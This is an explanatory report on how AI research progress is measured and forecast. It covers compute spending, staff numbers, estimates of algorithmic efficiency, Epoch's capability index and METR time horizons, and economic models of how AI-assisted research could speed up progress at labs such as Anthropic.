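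*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) traces the growth from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x a year.

Growth in spending can differ greatly from growth in computing power. Anthropic's compute bill was about 77% higher in the third quarter than in the second, but $5.0 billion of it went on short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. If short-term compute cost twice as much per unit (an invented ratio) and Anthropic bought none of it in the second quarter, the amount of compute would have risen by only about 30%. Over several years, growth in spending tends to understate growth in computing power, because chips improve and each dollar buys more computing.

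Spending commitments are a less direct measure of research than current spending. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Anthropic may never spend some of this money. For example, Tom's Hardware lists a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion that Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

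### Research, training and serving customers

A developer uses the same chips for research and for serving customers, so its total compute spending overstates what it spends on research. Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's research spending by subtracting the cost of serving customers, and a generous allowance for free users, from its total compute spending. The remainder, which covers training, research and internal use, was at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, about half of the total. In the first half of 2026 it was at least $5.9 billion, about two thirds of the total. Spending on these uses therefore grew about fivefold, while total compute spending grew less than fourfold.

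That remainder still combines activities as different as final training runs, experiments and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The exact amounts are uncertain because the breakdown relies on press reports and estimates of what each training run cost, but the final runs would have to have cost several times more than Epoch thinks to account for most of the research and development spending.

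Chan and colleagues would like companies to track this distribution of compute, which they consider relatively easy. They also suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the calculations each chip can do per second, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second, at 40% of full speed for 90 days would use about 3 × 10^26 calculations. If the run actually lasted 60 days at 30% of full speed, the true figure would be half that.

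Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Such estimates have become harder to make because developers rarely publish training details, including how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Training compute is also a poor measure of research effort, since a company could double its experiments without changing the size of its next training run.

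Experiment compute is the closest of these measures to research itself, but outsiders have the least data on it. Even a complete record would not measure the quality of the experiments. A thousand runs that test minor variations of one idea may use as much compute as a single run that finds a better method.

### Staff numbers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up about 170% from a year earlier, according to Financial Express, which implies it had about 2,000 then. These totals include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, so they are only a rough guide to the number of researchers, especially at a company whose sales are growing fast.

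Outside estimates of staff numbers are more reliable for growth rates than for totals. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's staff was growing about 3x a year, close to the 2.7x the company has now reported, and that OpenAI's was growing about 1.7x a year. But market-research firms have counted roughly twice as many OpenAI staff as press reports have.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than its staff, from about $1.0 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025 to about $1.9 million in the same quarter of 2026. Some of the increase comes from expensive short-term contracts and some from a larger number of customers, so the increase alone does not show that AI is replacing researchers.

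### Software progress as a remainder

Developers keep most improvements in algorithms and data secret, so forecasters infer them from the part of models' improvement that growth in training compute can't explain. Forecasters call this remainder software progress. Economists use the same method to estimate how much of a country's economic growth comes from better technology rather than from extra workers and machines.

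The calculation has three inputs: how fast capability rises, how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds when the methods stay the same, and how fast training compute grows. It is easiest in powers of ten:

software growth = (points gained per year ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute) − growth in training compute

In an invented example, an index rises by 15 points a year, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Effective compute must therefore grow by 1.5 powers of ten a year, or about 32x. If training compute grows 4x a year, or 0.6 powers of ten, software progress accounts for the remaining 0.9 powers of ten, or about 8x a year.

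The second input is hard to measure because researchers need models of different sizes built with the same methods, and developers release few of those. In the table, only this input changes, while the 15 points and the 4x growth in training compute stay the same.

| Points added by a tenfold increase in compute | Growth in effective compute | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 100x | 25x |
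| 10 | 32x | 8x |
| 12.5 | 16x | 4x |

A modest error in one input changes the answer from 4x to 25x. Errors in training compute matter less. If training compute had actually grown 6x, software progress in the middle row would be about 5x instead of 8x.

The remainder also includes gains that few people would call software progress. Models that spend longer on each answer can score higher without extra training compute, and developers may train on tasks that closely resemble the tests. Software progress also requires chips, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. If a company's experiment compute grows fivefold in a year, faster software progress may have come from buying hardware, though the calculation attributes none of it to compute.

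### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Published estimates of the yearly drop in compute needed for a given capability range from no drop to 60-fold. The next table shows how the cost of training a model that costs $100 million today would change at each rate if chip prices stayed the same.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | $11 million |
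| Amodei, January 2025 | about 4x | $6 million |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | about 6x (range 1x to 50x) | $2.8 million (range $100 million to $40,000) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 16x to 60x | $390,000 to $28,000 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models predicted the next word in standard texts, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of roughly 2x to 5x a year. The test is consistent over a long period, but it misses most of what post-training adds, such as programming skill, which can improve greatly without any improvement in next-word prediction.

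Amodei's figure was a guess in an essay, though he could see a leading developer's research when he made it. Epoch AI's later estimate is higher partly because it relies on scores from many benchmarks and so also covers post-training. Its range is very wide because the result depends on the uncertain relation between compute and scores, and on training compute that developers have mostly not disclosed.

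The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, instead estimated what it calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a capability that another model already has. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods, train on stronger models' answers and aim for tests that it knows a model can pass. A developer at the frontier can do much less of this. MIRI's figure could therefore be right and still be a poor guide to how fast the best models improve. It is more useful for estimating how soon many developers will be able to afford a dangerous capability.

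Some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones, so an efficiency gain measured on small models may overstate or understate the gain in a frontier model.

The table does not show that software progress has accelerated, because the 3x and 6x estimates come from studies that used different tests and different models, and 3x is well inside Epoch's range. To show acceleration, researchers would have to apply one method to two periods and find a difference larger than the method's error. For frontier progress, 3x to 6x seems a reasonable working assumption, but a forecast that depends on which end of that range is right is not very reliable.

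### What automation does to these figures

Headcount stops tracking research labour once AI agents do some of the work, because a company can then add labour without hiring. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code is a poor measure of research, but if research labour per employee rose by even a small fraction of that increase, Anthropic's research labour grew faster than its staff.

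Running research agents takes computing power that could otherwise go to experiments or customers. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Agents that propose more experiments also lengthen the wait for the remaining chips, and researchers disagree about how much that would slow the work.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of R&D spending, the fraction that goes to equipment and computing power rather than staff pay. If companies replace researchers' work with agents, this share should rise. But it can also rise without automation, or stay the same while automation spreads.

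Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and $1 million of agent time achieves as much as one researcher does in a year. These numbers are all invented. In the second year, the lab hires nobody and spends six times as much on agents as in the first, using either new money or money taken from experiments and training.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, with new money | Year 2, with the same budget |
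|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Pay | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Experiments and training | $1,400 million | $1,400 million | $900 million |
| Running agents | $100 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Total R&D spending | $2,000 million | $2,500 million | $2,000 million |
| Capital share | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Research labour, in researcher-years | 600 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
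| Experiment and training compute per researcher-year | $2.3 million | $1.3 million | $0.8 million |

Research labour rises by 83% in both versions of the second year, although headcount doesn't change. In the version with new money, the capital share rises to 80%, which an outsider might correctly take as a sign of automation. But the share would also have reached 80% if the lab had spent the extra $500 million on experiments and left its agents unchanged.

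With the same budget, agents would now be doing more than half of the lab's research labour, and each researcher-year would have about a third as much compute for experiments and training as before. The lab might progress faster or slower, depending on how much its research needs experiments. An outsider would see no change in headcount, total spending or capital share, and could detect the shift only from a breakdown of the compute.

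The example also assumes that the price of agents stays the same. If better models halved the cost of agent work, the lab could buy twice as much of it for $600 million, and its research labour would rise to 1,700 researcher-years with no change in its spending.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's R&D spending rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and its estimate of research compute rose by about the same factor. The capital share of Anthropic's R&D therefore seems to have changed little in a year when its engineers handed most of their coding to AI. Higher pay could have hidden some of the effect of this automation, since employees at a company preparing to go public often receive stock that has risen in value. AI agents may also have used some compute that would otherwise have gone to experiments. The estimate can't show whether this happened, because it combines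 training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude in a single figure.

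## Trends in capability scores

Test scores are the most direct public evidence of how fast AI is improving, but no single test stays useful for long. Early models all score near zero on a very hard benchmark, and new models soon all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI's ECI combines many benchmarks to avoid this problem. METR instead bases its time horizons on one set of tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

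### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Few models take every benchmark, so a simple average would depend on which tests each model happened to take. The ECI relies instead on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

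probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success rises with ability. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

When a model has taken several benchmarks, its scores show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. Suppose model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and a is 1 for both. By the formula, X's ability is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the two benchmarks are 3 units apart. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is 2 units above X's. The formula also predicts that Y would have scored 95% on the easy benchmark.

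Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point has no natural size, and a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Any claim that the index is rising faster depends on the assumption that a point represents as much progress at 160 as at 130. This is a reasonable convention, but Epoch can't prove it.

### One line or two

To test for acceleration, researchers plot scores against release dates and compare how well the data fit a single straight line and two lines that join at a break date. They try many break dates and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors.

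one line: score = p + q × time

two joined lines: score = p + q × time + r × (time since the break), where the last term is zero before the break

The slope is q before the break and q + r after it, so the acceleration factor is (q + r) / q. If q is 8 points a year and r is 7, the factor is about 1.9.

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because the change of slope between them can be zero. A fair test therefore has to penalise the extra flexibility. Epoch uses the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each estimated number. The second line adds two, the break date and the change of slope. With 20 models, two lines beat one only if they reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 26%.

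A curve can fit past scores well by luck, so Epoch also tested how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. It fitted each curve to models released before a cut-off date, checked the predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

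Epoch applied this test to four measures. These were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It prepared the scores for each measure in four ways:

- **Record-setters only:** models that beat every earlier model when they came out.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
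- **Daily maximum:** the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records.
- **Daily interpolation:** a straight line from each record to the next, so that the score rises a little every day.

Interpolation prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Suppose a developer's research advances by a steady 12 points a year. It releases one model at the start of the first year, then one a month from the start of the second. The daily maximum stays at its starting level for the first year and averages 17.5 points higher in the second, although research advanced by only 12. With interpolation, the average rises by exactly 12, because the first year's average includes progress that the developer had made but not yet released.

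Epoch reached similar conclusions with all four ways of preparing the data. Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well. Although the study is good evidence that progress became faster, it is therefore weak evidence on whether progress is still accelerating.

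The exception was WeirdML, where a single line fit the scores best. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, in data up to December 2025. This was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The differences between 14, 15 and 16 are small enough to come from the choice of dates. On this index, the best public models began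 improving faster in 2024 and have since improved at a nearly constant rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

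probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6. With those values, the model should complete about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

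A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the model works by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could do.

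METR (2026) published version 1.1 of the series in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. Horizons have doubled faster in recent years:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Comparing the top and bottom rows understates the change, because the period since 2019 includes the fast years since 2024. But the choice of tasks affects the result. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

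### Errors in the time horizons

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had included a penalty on large values of β that made every curve too shallow (METR, 2026). For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20% difference in horizon is only about a month of progress, and an error of a factor of two is three months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too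 short. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least reliable. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate drops below half, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the curve fitted to its results.

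A model's measured time horizon can fall even when its performance improves. In one check on Opus 4.6, METR changed the results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been keeping the curve shallow. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowered the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. Understanding AI reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

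The intervals are also too wide for comparisons over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that they overlap substantially for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously better. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get little harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024, so it probably exaggerates how much progress accelerated that year. It can't explain the later growth, which happened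 beyond that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, a doubling roughly every 100 days.

### Tests with longer and less tidy tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them and none involves working with other agents. He also considers METR's sample of people small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His objection to the tasks is stronger against the time horizons than against their trend, because unrealistic tasks can exaggerate what models can do at work and still show that models are improving faster than before.

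The trend on real work may be different. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds much shorter horizons than METR's. At 80% success, the horizon in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This covers only a few months, and the success rate could fall if staff give better models harder work. Even so, the data are a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to whole jobs.

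METR released new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

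### What changed in 2024

Reasoning models are the most popular explanation for the faster progress. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds to Epoch's evidence for this by testing models without letting them write out their reasoning. Under that restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that written reasoning accounts for much of the recent growth.

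The ECI's break in April 2024 is compatible with a change that began with reasoning models, even though OpenAI did not release o1, its first full reasoning model, until that December. The break is the point where two joined lines meet, and such lines can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and then also rise faster, the two lines meet before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about 5 points in December would put the meeting point in April. o1 beat the previous record by 6 points.

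A closely related explanation is that developers used more computing power for reinforcement learning. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the resulting speedup would be temporary. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their compute, but once it uses a large share, they can expand it only about as fast as they acquire chips. The essay predicted that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, after two fast years that would make them about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026, which is some evidence against the forecast, but the forecast extends through 2027 and could still prove correct.

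80% horizons appear to have grown more slowly since OpenAI's o3 model, but this may come from the curve used to estimate them. In METR's March analysis, other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. This weakens the evidence that led some readers of the essay to think the slowdown had already begun.

Epoch can't separate the effects of reasoning, reinforcement learning and longer computation per answer, because developers introduced all three over the same few months. The difference matters for forecasting because a company can expand a cheap method quickly only until it becomes expensive, while a better method of reasoning might keep improving without much more compute.

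Developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Training on these subjects would produce real gains in them but make the measures overstate progress elsewhere. Training on the test tasks themselves would distort the scores more. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's data had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that the best models reached in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizon by training them on a few subjects, perhaps without intending to.

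Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one public task, training a small chatbot, that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the result instead reflects how much a handful of tasks can move a model's time horizon. Tuning probably contributed something to the trend, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private.

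AI assistance is the least plausible cause of the 2024 change. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, released that May, at about 6 minutes, and a model at that level could have helped researchers only with small pieces of code. Even in early 2026, AI made Anthropic's researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, according to an estimate Todd cites in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thinks this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. AI assistance is a much more plausible cause of what happened later in 2026.

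### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a new slope

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6 on the AECI, its version of the index. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend.

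One model is not enough to tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's estimates depended heavily on when the trend was assumed to change. Growth had become 1.9 times as fast if the change came at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later.

Todd thought the most likely explanation for the acceleration was a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing size at that rate. He also considered two explanations under which the acceleration would last. Models might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

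Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only 1.0 point above the old line. This is consistent with a single jump, but Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos and came too soon to benefit much from any help Mythos gave to researchers. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but they were not independent evidence because they were calculated by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more coding and multi-step tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

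METR's time horizon could not settle the dispute either. Todd expected a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's test suite. Alexander Barry also pointed out that METR had tested an early version of the model, which seems to have been notably weaker than the version Anthropic launched in April.

Later models provided a better test of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up or had only jumped once. If progress had become 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, Anthropic's best model would have been about 6 points above the old trend line by April 2026, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. By October 2026, the gap would have grown to about 12 points, compared with about 6 after a single jump.

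METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the trend line suddenly becomes about twice as steep around that month when the plot includes three internal models. Mowshowitz accepts that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the public models' scores alone, but says the internal models rule this out. A faster growth rate now explains Anthropic's scores better than a single jump, but the evidence depends heavily on the three internal models, which outsiders can't test.

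The size of the change is less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

### Why public scores lag

Anthropic's scores can accelerate while the public ECI record rises steadily, for three reasons. Todd notes that Anthropic was behind on the ECI before Mythos, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the record does. Anthropic's index also weights skills differently from Epoch's. Finally, the ECI record includes only models that outsiders can test, while the strongest evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from models it has not released.

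A constant wait before release doesn't change the measured rate of progress. If every model comes out three months after its developer finishes it, the trend line for released models is three months late but just as steep. A lengthening wait makes that line flatter. Suppose a company improves its best model by 15 points a year, and over one year the wait grows from two months to six. The public sees only eight months of progress that year, or 10 points. If the company later cut the wait back to two months over the course of a year, the public would see 20 points of progress in that year, even though the pace of research hadn't changed.

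Adding internal models to a plot removes the lag only if every model is dated the same way. If a plot dated public models by release and internal models by the end of training, a two-month wait between the two would make the internal models look about 2 points further ahead at Anthropic's old rate of progress.

Independent testing adds a further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and in the summer of 2026 it still had not published horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

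## Models of how automated research changes the pace

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because of AI. To double its overall pace of progress, a company has to more than double the speed of its researchers, because their work is only one of the things that make models better. Economists and forecasters use simple equations to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work, and whether the faster progress could sustain itself.

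### Speeding up part of the work

The general form of Amdahl's law applies to a job in which AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a fraction f = 0.8 of the work is done s = 10 times faster, that work takes 8% of the old total time and the rest still takes 20%. The whole job takes 28% as long as before, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

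| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Raising the automated share of research work from 80% to 95% less than doubles the overall speed-up if AI works ten times as fast as people, but more than triples it if AI works a hundred times as fast. A company could therefore automate most of its research without dramatic results, then gain far more from automating the last few tasks.

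The formula leaves out what a researcher gains by doing more of the tasks that have sped up. Economists often allow for this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power, called its weight, and multiplies the results. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, doing ten times as much of the accelerated work and the same amount of the rest multiplies output by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Whether a real team gets closer to 6.3 or to the formula's 3.6 depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as good judgement.

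### From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 4x a year, so that effective compute grows 16x. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 16 × 16, or 256x. If training compute still grows only 4x, algorithmic efficiency must grow 64x, which is 4 × 4 × 4, or three years of progress at the old rate.

Let a be the share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must become (1 + a)/a times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. That is 3 times as fast when a is one half and 2.5 times as fast when a is two thirds.

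Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same experiment compute, researchers would have to work 9 times as fast to triple the rate of progress, and 6.25 times as fast to multiply it by 2.5.

Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is one third, the required labour uplift is the cube of the algorithmic speed-up, or between 16x and 27x. But if a company can't find enough good researchers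 at any salary, labour's weight is higher than its share of spending, and the required uplift is smaller.

### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to the observed doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates that algorithmic progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Squaring this range gives a labour uplift of about 4x to 9x.

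Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at the new pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months of faster progress, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

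To see how large the adjustment can be, suppose that algorithms normally become 3x as efficient each year, and that research effort has to grow in proportion to efficiency to keep up that pace. After three months at three times the normal pace, algorithms are about 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so research needs 1.7 times as much effort. If labour and experiment compute count equally and only labour can increase, labour must rise by the square of 1.7, or about 3x. The original 9x becomes 27x. If the pace of algorithmic progress has only doubled, the same calculation turns 4x into about 7x. Cotra's 10x is towards the bottom of this range.

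A 10x uplift means everyone works ten times as fast, which is much more than the gain from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Her estimate is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic staff reported informally, but the agreement is weak support for it because her range is wide and the staff were judging their own productivity.

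Some critics think Anthropic's chip purchases explain more of its progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who observed that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as that trend implied, the required labour uplift would halve, from 9x to 4.5x. This objection could reduce her estimate considerably without showing that AI had little effect.

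### Whether labour can replace compute

More careful researchers can get the same knowledge from fewer experiments, but only up to a point. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ equals 1. A more general function, with equal weights, is:

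research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10x labour | 1,000x labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

The choice of σ matters fairly little for a 10x uplift unless σ is very low, but it matters enormously for a 1,000x uplift. Evidence that AI has already sped up research is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if AI did nearly all of it. But if σ were 0.5, no increase in labour alone could triple algorithmic progress in this example. If AI did cause most of Anthropic's doubling, either labour can replace compute more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or experiment compute has also grown unusually fast.

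In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From these changes they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

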